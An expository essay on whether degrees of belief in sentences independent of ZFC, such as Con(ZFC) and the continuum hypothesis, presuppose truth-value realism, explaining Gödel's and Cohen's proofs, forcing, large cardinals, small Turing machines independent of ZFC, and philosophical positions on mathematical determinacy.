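# Whether degrees of belief in formally undecidable sentences require realism about mathematical truth

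## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nearly all of modern mathematics follows from ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory. Nobody has derived a contradiction from these axioms, but Kurt Gödel proved that if ZFC is consistent, its consistency cannot be derived from ZFC itself. A mathematician might still give the sentence "ZFC is consistent", or Con(ZFC) for short, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief). What is the remaining 0.1 of doubt about?

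Gowers (2023) observes that mathematicians believe unproved statements to varying degrees, so sorting statements into true, false and unknown gives a crude picture of their work. Friedman (2013) says it is of great importance to have varied reasons for believing Con(ZFC) or its negation. He makes this point in a mailing-list post with the subject line *Con(ZFC) is trivial*, a claim he rejects.

Logicians disagree about what such a belief amounts to. On the same mailing list, Kanovei took belief in Con(ZFC) to be a prediction that working mathematicians will never run into a contradiction in ZFC. Holmes, in *con ZFC*, replied that he believes it as a true statement of arithmetic. If ZFC is inconsistent but every derivation of a contradiction is longer than anything people or their machines will ever write down, Kanovei's prediction comes true and Holmes's statement is false. The prediction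 also comes true if the statement is true, so it deserves at least as much credence, and someone could give the statement 0.9 and the prediction 0.99. Because the prediction is about human beings, it can be right or wrong whatever numbers turn out to be. Holmes's statement raises a philosophical worry because it covers infinitely many possible derivations: if no proof settles a claim about all of them, what makes the claim true or false?

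### Theories, proofs and models

A formal language has a fixed stock of symbols and exact rules for building sentences from them. A theory is a set of axioms in such a language, together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, for adding one, for addition and multiplication, and for induction (if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it). Mathematicians can treat numbers as sets of a special kind, and ZFC, the usual theory of sets, then proves everything that PA proves and much more.

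A proof is a finite string of symbols, so we can code it as a number and check it by calculation. Con(ZFC) is then the claim that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. This is a Pi-1 sentence, which means it claims that every number has some property a computer can check, in this case the property of not coding such a proof. A Sigma-1 sentence claims that at least one number has some property of this kind, and the negation of Con(ZFC) is an example.

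A model of a theory is a structure, meaning some objects and an interpretation of the symbols, in which all the axioms come out true. The standard model of arithmetic is 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no further elements. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the familiar numbers and then extra elements that lie beyond all of them, and in which every axiom of PA still holds. A theory proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models. An independent sentence, one that the theory neither proves nor refutes, is therefore true in some of its models and false in others. ("Formally undecidable" is another name for the same thing.)

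If ZFC is consistent, Con(ZFC) is still false in some models of PA. In such a model, an element that is not an ordinary number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. This element doesn't code a proof that anybody could write out, because real proofs have ordinary numbers as their codes.

A completion is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language that makes all the axioms true. Each model of the axioms determines a completion, in which the true sentences are those that hold in the model, and every completion comes from some model in this way. Most mathematicians take arithmetical truth to be the completion determined by the standard model, but PA's axioms do not single out that completion.

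### Goodstein's theorem

A sentence is independent only relative to some theory, and independence from one theory need not leave its truth in doubt. A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 is an example. Write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on down. Kirby and Paris's *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* uses the example of 266, which is 2⁸ + 2³ + 2¹; the exponent 8 is itself 2³, and 3 is 2 + 1. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue in this way.

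The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for a very long time. According to Wolfram Science, it reaches 0 at element number 3 × 2^402653211 − 2, a number with more than 121 million digits. By Goodstein's theorem, every such sequence reaches 0.

The proof replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal. (Ordinals extend the counting numbers past the finite ones.) Changing base 2 to base 3 doesn't change the resulting ordinal, subtracting 1 makes it smaller, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. This argument works in ZFC, but second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, is enough, according to Wikipedia's *Goodstein's theorem*.

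Kirby and Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not suffice. One explanation lies in how fast the lengths of the sequences grow. PA proves that many computable functions return a value for every input, but another computable function eventually overtakes all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, Cichon verified that one can compute this function by elementary means from a function derived from Goodstein's sequences. A PA proof that the sequences always end would therefore yield a PA proof that the overtaking function always returns a value, but no such proof exists. For any single starting number, PA can still prove that the sequence ends, because the whole sequence is one finite calculation.

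A person who reasoned in PA alone would have to leave Goodstein's theorem open, and might give it 0.9, while a person who accepts ZFC gives it 1. Hardly anyone concludes from PA's inability to prove the theorem that it is neither true nor false. Similarly, Con(ZFC) can be proved by adding to ZFC an axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, which is a kind of very large infinite set. Holmes remarks that some people probably find the existence of such a set clear, but the proof helps only those who trust the extra axiom. One could just as well add Con(ZFC) itself as an axiom and prove it in a single line, and someone who gives Con(ZFC) 0.9 should not become more confident as a result.

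### Truth without objects

Truth-value realism about some part of mathematics is the view that each of its sentences is true or false whether or not anyone can prove it. Someone who thinks this about Con(ZFC) is a truth-value realist about sentences of that kind. A sentence with a definite truth value is called determinate. Øystein Linnebo's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states truth-value realism for all of mathematics and distinguishes it from object realism, the view that abstract mathematical objects exist.

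Neither view entails the other. Many sets might exist while the vocabulary of set theory fails to pick out a single collection of them, which would leave some sentences without a unique truth value. Conversely, a sentence might have a determinate truth value even if there are no numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* give the example of Geoffrey Hellman, who takes a sentence of arithmetic to mean that, necessarily, it holds in any structure that satisfies a strengthened form of Peano's axioms. This reading does not require numbers to exist.

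*On Ontology and Realism in Mathematics* (Gaifman 2012) reports that Stewart Shapiro drew the same distinction in 1997, between realism about existence and realism about truth. Philosophers usually trace it to the logician Georg Kreisel, because Michael Dummett credited him with the remark that the problem is the objectivity of mathematics rather than the existence of its objects. Gaifman searched many of Kreisel's publications without finding the remark, and he suspects that Dummett coined it himself while reading a footnote in Kreisel's 1958 review of Wittgenstein. The distinction is useful for credences because a colleague who thinks there are no numbers can wonder about the same question as the mathematician whose credence is 0.9, provided that some account like Hellman's works.

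Truth-value realism also comes in degrees. Gaifman tests for it with a list of questions, asking whether each has an objective answer that does not depend on anyone's ability to find it. The list begins with the largest prime factor of a specific, gigantic number. It then asks whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2), and whether an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic is true. The continuum hypothesis (CH), which says that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers, comes near the end. Only a few "ultrafinitists" reject the idea that the prime factor question has an objective answer. Finitists and intuitionists first object at the polynomial equations, except where a proof of the kind they accept decides the matter. Gaifman judges that the great majority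 of mathematicians are realists about all of arithmetic. Leading set theorists disagree about whether CH has an objective answer.

Con(ZFC) is low on this list because it is a Pi-1 sentence. Every Pi-1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in the natural numbers, so holding that Con(ZFC) is determinate requires only a modest realism. Goodstein's theorem and the twin prime conjecture are one step up, as Pi-2 sentences, which say that for every number there is another that passes a computable test. CH is about sets of real numbers, so realism about arithmetic does not imply that it is determinate.

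### Doubt about theorems and doubt about independent sentences

The textbook laws of probability rule out doubt about theorems. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls an assignment of probabilities coherent if it gives every logical truth probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and makes the probability of A equal to the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

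Suppose a coherent reasoner gives every axiom credence 1, and B is a theorem. Let A be the conjunction of the finitely many axioms used in B's proof. A also has probability 1. "A and not B" is a contradiction, so it has probability 0, and by the third condition "A and B" has the same probability as A, which is 1. B is at least as probable as "A and B", so it must also have probability 1, however long its proof is and whether or not anyone has found it.

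Yuan's example of what this leaves out is the 10^100th digit of pi. Nobody has the computing power to find it, so Yuan gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yet the axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so a coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms would assign probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the others. Yuan's assignment therefore violates the laws of probability, but it is still sensible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for this kind of uncertainty, called a logical inductor, which assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including the independent ones.

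A person can be uncertain about an independent sentence and still have coherent credences. Yuan credits Gaifman with a theorem that coherent credences assigning 1 to every axiom amount to a probability distribution over the theory's models. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it holds in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Unlike the theory's theorems, which hold in every model, an independent sentence holds in only some, so coherence alone allows it any credence from 0 to 1. Deriving more consequences of the axioms will never force that credence to 0 or 1.

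If the mathematician who gives Con(ZFC) credence 0.9 is coherent and certain of PA, then, oddly, ZFC must be consistent. If it were inconsistent, some finite derivation would end in a contradiction, PA would prove that this derivation exists, and so PA would refute Con(ZFC). The mathematician would then have to give Con(ZFC) credence 0. The other 0.1 goes to nonstandard models of PA, in which a nonstandard element counts as the code of such a derivation, even though no real derivation exists. Yuan describes a coherent reasoner as unsure which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

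The human mathematician surely fears something else, a real contradiction that nobody has found yet. This fear is much closer to Yuan's uncertainty about the digit. But a long enough calculation would settle the digit whatever it is, whereas a search through all ZFC proofs settles Con(ZFC) only if the sentence is false, because otherwise the search never ends.

Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis (CH). Nor could a search for a counterexample among the natural numbers show that CH is false. A truth-value realist about set theory can still say that a credence of 0.5 in CH expresses ignorance about sets. It is much less clear what anyone else with that credence would be ignorant of.

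### Having a credence, coherence and calibration

Whether degrees of belief require realism involves three questions, which may have different answers. One is whether a person can have a credence in a sentence that may have no truth value. If believing something means taking it to be true, then a credence of 0.5 seems to mean being half-sure that the sentence is true, and a person convinced that the continuum hypothesis has no truth value has nothing to be half-sure of. If a credence is more like a readiness to bet or plan in a certain way, that person may still be able to have one in the hypothesis.

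To be coherent, credences must obey the laws of probability, which require, for example, that the credences in a sentence and in its negation add up to 1. This seems reasonable if one of the two has to be true. But a person who suspects that neither is true might prefer to give both a low credence, and anyone who defends the laws of probability for such sentences needs to give that person a reason to follow them.

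Calibration is agreement between credences and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 90% of the days when she forecasts a 90% chance of rain. We can, in principle, check credences about far-off digits of pi in the same way, because a computer can calculate the digits. But ZFC can neither prove nor refute sentences that are independent of it, so its proofs can't supply the results. Those would have to come from whether the sentences are true, if they have truth values, or from a stronger theory that decides them.

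## What Gödel's and Cohen's results establish

Con(ZFC) and the continuum hypothesis (CH) are both independent of ZFC if ZFC proves no false Sigma-1 sentences, but the proofs work differently. Gödel showed how to write sentences about numbers that a theory cannot settle, and for the simplest of these we can work out whether they are true in the standard model. The proofs about CH change which sets a model contains but not its natural numbers, and they provide no evidence about whether CH is true.

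### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

Gödel began his 1931 proof by turning facts about proofs into facts about numbers. We can assign a number to each symbol of PA's language, then code each finite string of symbols, and each finite list of strings, as a single number. Any code works if a computer can translate in both directions. A computer can then check whether the number m codes a proof of the sentence with code n, and a formula of arithmetic expresses this relation between m and n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that PA proves the formula for each pair of numbers that stands in the relation and refutes it for each pair that does not.

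The second step produces a sentence about its own code. Some formulas contain a blank, such as "x is even". Take a formula like this, find its code n, and put the number n in the blank. The result is a sentence with its own code, which we can call d(n). A computer can calculate d(n) from n. Now let k be the code of this formula:

"No number codes a PA proof of the sentence whose code is d(x)."

Putting k in the blank gives a sentence that logicians call G:

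"No number codes a PA proof of the sentence whose code is d(k)."

By definition, d(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k in the blank of the formula with code k, and that sentence is G. PA proves this value of d(k), so it also proves that G holds if and only if G has no proof in PA.

Suppose PA proved G. Some number would code the proof, and PA would prove that it does. PA would then prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to the negation of G. PA would thus prove both G and its negation, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

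Showing that PA doesn't refute G takes a stronger assumption than consistency. Suppose PA is consistent but proves the negation of G, and so proves that some number codes a proof of G. Since PA is consistent, no number does. PA would then prove of each number that it doesn't code such a proof, while also proving that some number does. This isn't a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many separate facts. To rule it out, we have to assume that PA proves no false Sigma-1 sentences. Logicians call this 1-consistency, and anyone who thinks PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers already accepts it.

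In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found another sentence, R, that PA can neither prove nor refute if PA is consistent. R is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code. Suppose PA is consistent. If PA proved R, no code smaller than that proof's would belong to a proof of the negation. PA could prove this case by case, and so would refute R. If PA refuted R, no code up to that of the refutation would belong to a proof of R, and PA could prove this too. It would follow in PA that any proof of R has a larger code than the refutation. This implies R, so PA would prove R. Both cases contradict the assumption that PA is consistent.

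These arguments apply to ZFC and to any other theory that contains a little arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise. If G is added to PA as an axiom, the same construction produces another sentence that the enlarged theory can't decide. Some weaker theories do settle every sentence in their language, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 for the theory of addition without multiplication.

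### Con(PA) and its denial

Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out part of the proof of the first theorem inside PA. That part showed that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. The arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses "PA is consistent", and "PA does not prove G" is equivalent to G, so PA proves that Con(PA) implies G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G and, as we have seen, be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The details are long, and the first full proof appeared only in 1939, in a book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

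Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on how we write the consistency sentence. Suppose we follow Rosser and count a proof only if no proof of the opposite conclusion has a smaller code. PA proves that 0 ≠ 1, and it also proves that no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code than this proof. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code and not count, so PA proves that it has no proof of 0 = 1 in Rosser's sense. If PA is consistent, the same proofs count on both definitions. Yet a coherent person who is certain of PA's axioms must be certain of Rosser's version, but may give the standard version, Con(PA), a credence of 0.9.

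Since PA doesn't prove Con(PA), adding the denial of Con(PA) to PA's axioms gives a consistent theory. (If the denial contradicted PA's axioms, PA would prove Con(PA) by contradiction.) The new theory proves that PA is inconsistent. It includes all of PA's axioms, so it also proves that it is inconsistent itself. A consistent theory can therefore refute its own consistency sentence, which is why the independence of Con(PA) from PA requires PA to be 1-consistent as well as consistent.

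Because the new theory is consistent, it has a model. Like the models of PA in which Con(ZFC) is false, this model has a nonstandard element c, which comes after all the ordinary numbers and satisfies the formula for coding a proof of a contradiction, in this case in PA. Since c has a successor c + 1 and a predecessor c − 1, which have their own neighbours, it belongs to a block of elements ordered like the integers.

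There are infinitely many of these blocks. No ordinary number of steps leads from c to 2c, so 2c is in a later block. Half of c (rounded down if necessary) is in an earlier block, which still comes after all the ordinary numbers. As with fractions, there is no first or last block, and there is always another between any two, which we can find by averaging a number from each. The "proof" that c codes has infinitely many symbols when counted from outside the model.

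### When independence implies truth

If a Pi-1 sentence is false in the standard model, some natural number is a counterexample, and PA can prove this by carrying out the calculation for that number. PA therefore refutes every false Pi-1 sentence, so all Pi-1 sentences independent of PA are true in the standard model. Their negations, the independent Sigma-1 sentences, are false there. The same holds for ZFC, which can do the same calculations.

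Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and checking all pairs of smaller primes gives a proof of this in PA. A proof that the conjecture is undecidable in PA would therefore show that it is true.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so no sentence is independent of it. To know that Con(ZFC) is independent of ZFC, we must therefore already know that ZFC is consistent. A mathematician who gives Con(ZFC) a credence of 0.9 should give no more than 0.9 to the claim that it is independent, and can't use its independence to become more confident in Con(ZFC).

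The argument fails for Pi-2 sentences. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If this is false, there is no such pair above some number n. PA can check the numbers after n one at a time, but refuting the conjecture in PA requires a proof that none of them begins another pair. This claim is a Pi-1 sentence, and PA may be unable to prove it even if it is true. A proof that PA can't settle the conjecture would therefore not show whether the conjecture is true.

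Independent Pi-2 sentences can be true or false in the standard model. Goodstein's theorem is a true one. An example of a false one, assuming PA is consistent, is "for every number n, some number greater than n codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". It is false because no number codes such a proof, but PA can't refute it. PA proves that any proof of a contradiction can be padded to make longer and longer ones, so refuting the sentence would yield a proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Independence also doesn't settle the truth value of sentences with more alternations of "for every" and "there is".

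### A machine that searches for a contradiction

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape and a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape, and which state comes next. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) describe a machine that derives the theorems of ZFC one after another and halts if it reaches 0 = 1. It runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent.

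"This machine runs forever" is a Pi-1 sentence because it means that, for every number n, the machine has not halted after n steps. If ZFC is consistent, the sentence is true but ZFC can't prove it. If ZFC is also 1-consistent, it can't prove that the machine halts either. Without 1-consistency, a consistent ZFC might still prove, falsely, that the machine halts. In a model of such a theory, the machine would halt after a nonstandard number of steps, but nobody who ran it would ever see it stop. According to an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018), some have argued that this is a real possibility for ZFC.

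Yedidia and Aaronson built a different machine, with 7,910 states. They expected that programming ZFC's axioms and the rules of logic directly would take a huge number of states, so their machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement of Harvey Friedman's about infinite graphs whose points are finite sets of fractions. According to Friedman, the statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a theory that adds certain large cardinal axioms to ZFC. If SRP is consistent, the machine runs forever, and ZFC can't prove that it does. However, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* points out that Friedman has not published a proof of the result this machine relies on.

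Stefan O'Rear soon returned to the direct search for a contradiction, which needed fewer states, first 1,919 and then 748. Andrew Wade got down to 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which was still the smallest known in early November, and formalised the result in Rocq, a program for checking proofs. Mathematicians have worked out the longest time any five-state machine can run before halting, using only methods available in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). The smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states.

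Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Running this machine could never show that it runs forever, but a proof of the hypothesis is enough. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge announced such a proof in November 2026 and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. By contrast, a proof that the 215-state machine runs forever would need assumptions beyond ZFC.

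### A model in which CH is true

Gödel proved that ZFC can't refute CH if ZFC is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, he did this in 1937 by looking at only some of the sets in a model and showing that they satisfy both ZFC and CH.

Gödel built the constructible sets in stages. The first stage is empty. Each new stage contains the sets that we can define using a formula about the members of the previous stage, where "every" and "some" refer only to those members. After infinitely many stages, we collect everything so far and continue, with one stage for each ordinal. A set is constructible if it appears at some stage.

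To see why CH holds among the constructible sets, we need to count sets of natural numbers, because there are exactly as many of these as there are real numbers. A set is countable if we can list its members using the natural numbers. There are only countably many formulas, so if one stage is countable, the next one is too. Every stage with a countable ordinal is therefore countable. The difficult part of Gödel's proof shows that every constructible set of natural numbers appears at one of these countable stages.

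There are ℵ₁ countable ordinals, where ℵ₁ is the smallest infinite size greater than that of the natural numbers. So there are ℵ₁ of these stages, and since each has countably many members, together they have only ℵ₁ members. Among the constructible sets, then, there are ℵ₁ sets of natural numbers, and no size lies between that of the natural numbers and ℵ₁.

Suppose we translate each sentence of set theory by replacing "every set" with "every constructible set" and "some set" with "some constructible set". ZF proves the translation of every axiom of ZFC, and of CH. We could then turn any derivation of a contradiction from ZFC and CH into a derivation of a contradiction in ZF. So if ZF is consistent, ZFC together with CH is consistent too.

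Matthew House, commenting on these machines alongside Shawn Ligocki, uses this kind of translation to explain why a small machine can test the consistency of ZFC without including all of ZFC's axioms. O'Rear's and Wade's machines omit the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity (which rules out, among others, sets that are members of themselves). Any contradiction in ZFC would translate into a contradiction in the shorter list of axioms, so the machines would still find one.

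### A model in which CH is false

In 1963 Cohen proved that ZFC can't prove CH either. His method, called forcing, starts with a model M of ZFC and adds new sets to it. We take M to be countable when seen from outside. M still contains sets that count as uncountable within M, because the lists that would show them to be countable are not themselves in M. (ZFC can't prove that it has a model, but it can prove that any finite selection of its axioms has one. That is enough, because a derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.)

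The aim is to add ℵ₂ new sets of natural numbers, where ℵ₂ is the next size after ℵ₁, as defined in M. These sets can be represented by a table with ℵ₂ rows and a column for each natural number. Each cell will contain a 0 or a 1, so each row will describe a set. A condition fills in finitely many cells. M contains all the conditions, but it won't contain the finished table.

We fill in the table by meeting a list of requirements. For example, any two rows must differ somewhere. At each stage we have filled in only finitely many cells, so we can always choose a column that is empty in both rows and put a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. For the same reason, we can make each row differ from every set of natural numbers in M. More generally, we meet every requirement that M can describe and that we can always meet by filling in finitely many more cells. M is countable, so we can list these requirements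 and meet them one by one.

We now add the finished table to M, together with all the sets that we can construct from it and the members of M. We call the result N. Cohen's key idea was forcing, a relation between conditions and sentences that we can define inside M. A condition forces a sentence if the sentence is true in N whenever the finished table agrees with the condition. Whenever a sentence is true in N, some finite part of the table forces it. Cohen used forcing to show that all the axioms of ZFC are true in N.

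M's ℵ₂ does not become a smaller size in N, even though N may contain functions that M lacks. Suppose N has a new function from M's ℵ₁ to M's ℵ₂. Two conditions that force different values for it at the same input must disagree about some cell. Because the conditions are finite, any collection of them that all disagree with each other is countable in M. So for each input, M contains a countable set of candidates that includes the function's value. There are only ℵ₁ candidates overall, so the function cannot cover all of ℵ₂. A similar argument shows that ℵ₁ does not become countable. N therefore has at least ℵ₂ sets of natural numbers, ℵ₁ lies between this size and that of the natural numbers, and CH is false in N.

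### Why forcing leaves arithmetic alone

N has new sets of natural numbers, but its natural numbers are the same as M's, including any nonstandard ones. In set theory the natural numbers are the finite ordinals, and forcing never adds an ordinal. Addition and multiplication are also the same in M and N. A sentence of arithmetic refers only to natural numbers and these operations, so it is true in N if and only if it is true in M.

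Cohen's method therefore can't show that a sentence of arithmetic is independent. Starting from the same M, it can't produce one model in which Goldbach's conjecture is true and another in which it is false, and it can't change the truth value of Con(ZFC). Models in which these sentences have different truth values must have different numbers, like the model of PA in which an element codes a contradiction.

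Gödel's constructible sets also include all the natural numbers of the original model. Suppose that ZFC and CH together prove a sentence of arithmetic. The constructible sets in any model of ZFC satisfy ZFC and CH, so the sentence is true there. The full model has the same natural numbers, so the sentence is true there too. The sentence is therefore true in every model of ZFC, so ZFC proves it without CH. A similar argument, using forcing, works for the denial of CH. Someone who became certain that CH is true, or that it is false, could not use that knowledge to prove anything about the natural numbers that ZFC doesn't already prove.

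### Large cardinals

Stronger axioms can settle Con(ZFC), which follows from the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. But in 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the familiar large cardinal axioms, including those that posit still larger infinite sets, do not settle CH.

The standard example is a measurable cardinal. An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if we can sort its subsets into "large" and "small" so that subsets with a single member are small, any subset that contains a large one is large, and whenever we divide κ into fewer than κ pieces, exactly one piece is large. Suppose M contains a measurable cardinal κ, and we use Cohen's table to make CH false. The table needs only ℵ₂ conditions, far fewer than κ.

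Forcing adds new subsets of κ, and we have to sort these too. Let A be one of them. We group the members of κ by which conditions force them to be in A. There are fewer than κ possible sets of conditions, so this divides κ into fewer than κ pieces, one of which is large. The members of this piece are either all in A or all outside it, because the same conditions force each of them to be in A. We count A as large if they are in A and small otherwise. With a little more work, one can check that this sorting meets the definition, so κ is still measurable in N even though CH is false there.

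We can also make CH true without losing the measurable cardinal. This time, the conditions are countable pieces of a list of length ℵ₁ that will eventually include every set of natural numbers in M. Forcing with these conditions adds the complete list but no new sets of natural numbers, so CH is true in the new model. There are again fewer than κ conditions, so κ is still measurable. (Gödel's method wouldn't work here, because Dana Scott had proved in 1961 that no cardinal is measurable among the constructible sets.)

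If ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, then it neither proves nor refutes CH. Similar arguments apply to the other familiar large cardinal axioms, many of which prove Con(ZFC). These results concern what follows from axioms, so on their own they don't establish whether CH has a truth value.

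## Which independent sentences have truth values

Gödel believed that CH is either true or false, and that ZFC fails to settle it only because its axioms describe the sets incompletely. Hugh Woodin, who has spent much of his career looking for axioms that would settle CH, also assumes that it has an answer. Joel David Hamkins calls this the universe view, on which there is one absolute universe of sets and every question about sets has a definite answer in it. *Formalism 25* (2025) quotes this definition alongside Hamkins's own multiverse view, which holds that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. Hamkins thinks that all of these universes exist. CH is true in some and false in others, and he sees no need for a further fact about whether it is true. If some of the universes have different natural numbers, Con(ZFC) could also vary between them.

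Solomon Feferman thought that every sentence of arithmetic is definite but that CH is not. Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, describes a common reason for this view, which is that the notion of an arbitrary set of natural numbers seems unclear in a way that the notion of a natural number does not. CH is about all such sets, whereas Con(ZFC) is only about numbers. Hartry Field, in *Which Undecidable Mathematical Sentences Have Determinate Truth Values?*, starts from the same distinction and tries to explain it. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, defends a similar view that he calls "Kroneckerian", after the idea that God made only one system of integers but many versions of everything else.

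Peter Koellner accepts truth values for a slightly wider range of sentences. According to *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (Cheng 2026), he thinks there is objective truth about numbers and sets of numbers, but he leaves CH open because it also involves sets of sets of numbers. In *Truth in Mathematics* (2022), Koellner compares the question with Einstein's discovery that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer. Mathematicians might one day discover that CH is relative in a similar way, but he argues that the independence proofs haven't shown this.

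### From independence to indeterminacy

The argument that there is no fact about CH because ZFC can't settle it needs another premise to be valid. Warren and Waxman (2016) supply one in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, namely that a sentence about sets is indeterminate if and only if it is independent of ZFC, so that truth about sets is just provability in ZFC.

Warren and Waxman then construct a parallel argument about PA and Rosser's sentence R. R is independent of PA, so if every arithmetical sentence independent of PA is indeterminate, R is indeterminate. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, since R is true in the standard model, like every Pi-1 sentence that PA can't decide. The same premise would also leave Goodstein's theorem without a truth value. One could reply that R is contrived, whereas mathematicians were asking about CH before anyone knew it was independent.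 Warren and Waxman accept that there are such differences, but the original argument still needs a reason to equate truth with provability for sets when we don't do so for numbers.

The extra premise, that independence implies indeterminacy, also undermines the premise that CH is independent of ZFC. "CH is independent of ZFC" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and Gödel's and Cohen's proofs allow ZFC to prove that it is equivalent to Con(ZFC). So if ZFC is 1-consistent, this sentence is itself independent of ZFC and, by the extra premise, indeterminate. We could avoid this by applying the extra premise only to sentences that go beyond arithmetic, but that distinction is Feferman's and needs its own defence.

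A sentence can be indeterminate without breaking the laws of logic. Warren and Waxman call a sentence determinately true if it is true on every interpretation that fits what our words mean. Field, in a mailing-list post with the subject line *Simpson query*, compares "set" to "bald". If George is a borderline case, "George is bald or George is not bald" is still true, but it isn't determinate which half is true. In the same way, Field would accept "CH or not CH" while denying that either half is determinately true. His premise is that nothing in the way we use the word "set" rules out the nonstandard models of set theory, which is much harder to refute than a premise about proof.

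### Kreisel's argument that CH has a truth value

In the late 1960s Georg Kreisel argued that second-order logic can rule out the unwanted models. ZFC has a separate axiom for each formula, under which the members of a given set that satisfy the formula form a set. The second-order version replaces these with a single axiom, under which any members of a set form a set, whether or not a formula picks them out.

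Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 that, given any two models of the second-order axioms, either they are copies of each other or one is a copy of an initial part of the other. CH is about sets of numbers, sets of these sets, and ways of pairing them off, all of which appear in the part that all these models share. CH is therefore true in all of them or false in all of them. Cohen's models are not counterexamples, because they don't satisfy the second-order axioms. They are countable, so they leave out most sets of natural numbers.

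Thomas Weston objected to this argument in 1976, although he agreed with Kreisel that CH has a truth value. Someone who doubts that CH has one probably doubts that "every set of natural numbers" refers to a definite collection. The phrase "any members whatsoever" in the second-order axiom refers to that same collection when we apply the axiom to the natural numbers. If, for each model, we read the phrase as covering only what that model contains, then M and N both satisfy the axiom, yet CH may be true in M and is false in N. As Warren and Waxman say, moving to second-order logic only pushes the question back a step.

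Kreisel's argument still shows that if it is definite which sets of numbers there are, and which sets of those sets there are, then CH has a truth value. This is compatible with Koellner's position, because he is confident only about the sets of numbers.

### Recent work on many universes

A pluralist about CH may still end up believing in a single universe. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) describes two ways to understand a theory of many worlds of sets. On the local view, each world is a genuine alternative, and CH is true in some worlds and false in others. On the global view, a single underlying universe contains the sets from all the worlds.

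Every set in this underlying universe is countable, because if a set is uncountable in one world, forcing can produce another world that contains a list of its members. But Cantor proved that a set of all sets of natural numbers would be uncountable, so the underlying universe has no such set. ZFC's power set axiom, which says that the subsets of any set form a set, is therefore false there. CH is a claim about the size of this missing set, so the usual question about CH no longer arises.

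*Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) suggests that the two sides may not disagree about any fact. Within a theory that describes one universe, there is trivially only one. A pluralist's universes are just sets or classes in some background theory. Without a background theory, neither claim has any content, which leaves the practical question of which theory to use. The paper mentions this view briefly and doesn't claim to defend it in full. If the view is right, Woodin and Hamkins are recommending different frameworks, and neither is mistaken about what exists.

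### Two copies of the numbers

PA has nonstandard models, so we can also ask what makes "natural number" definite. Charles Parsons gave an answer that doesn't rely on a definite collection of all sets of numbers. Suppose one language has two vocabularies for arithmetic, one red and one blue, each with its own zero and its own operation of adding one. Both satisfy PA's axioms, and induction is open-ended, meaning it applies to every property we can express, including properties that mix the two vocabularies.

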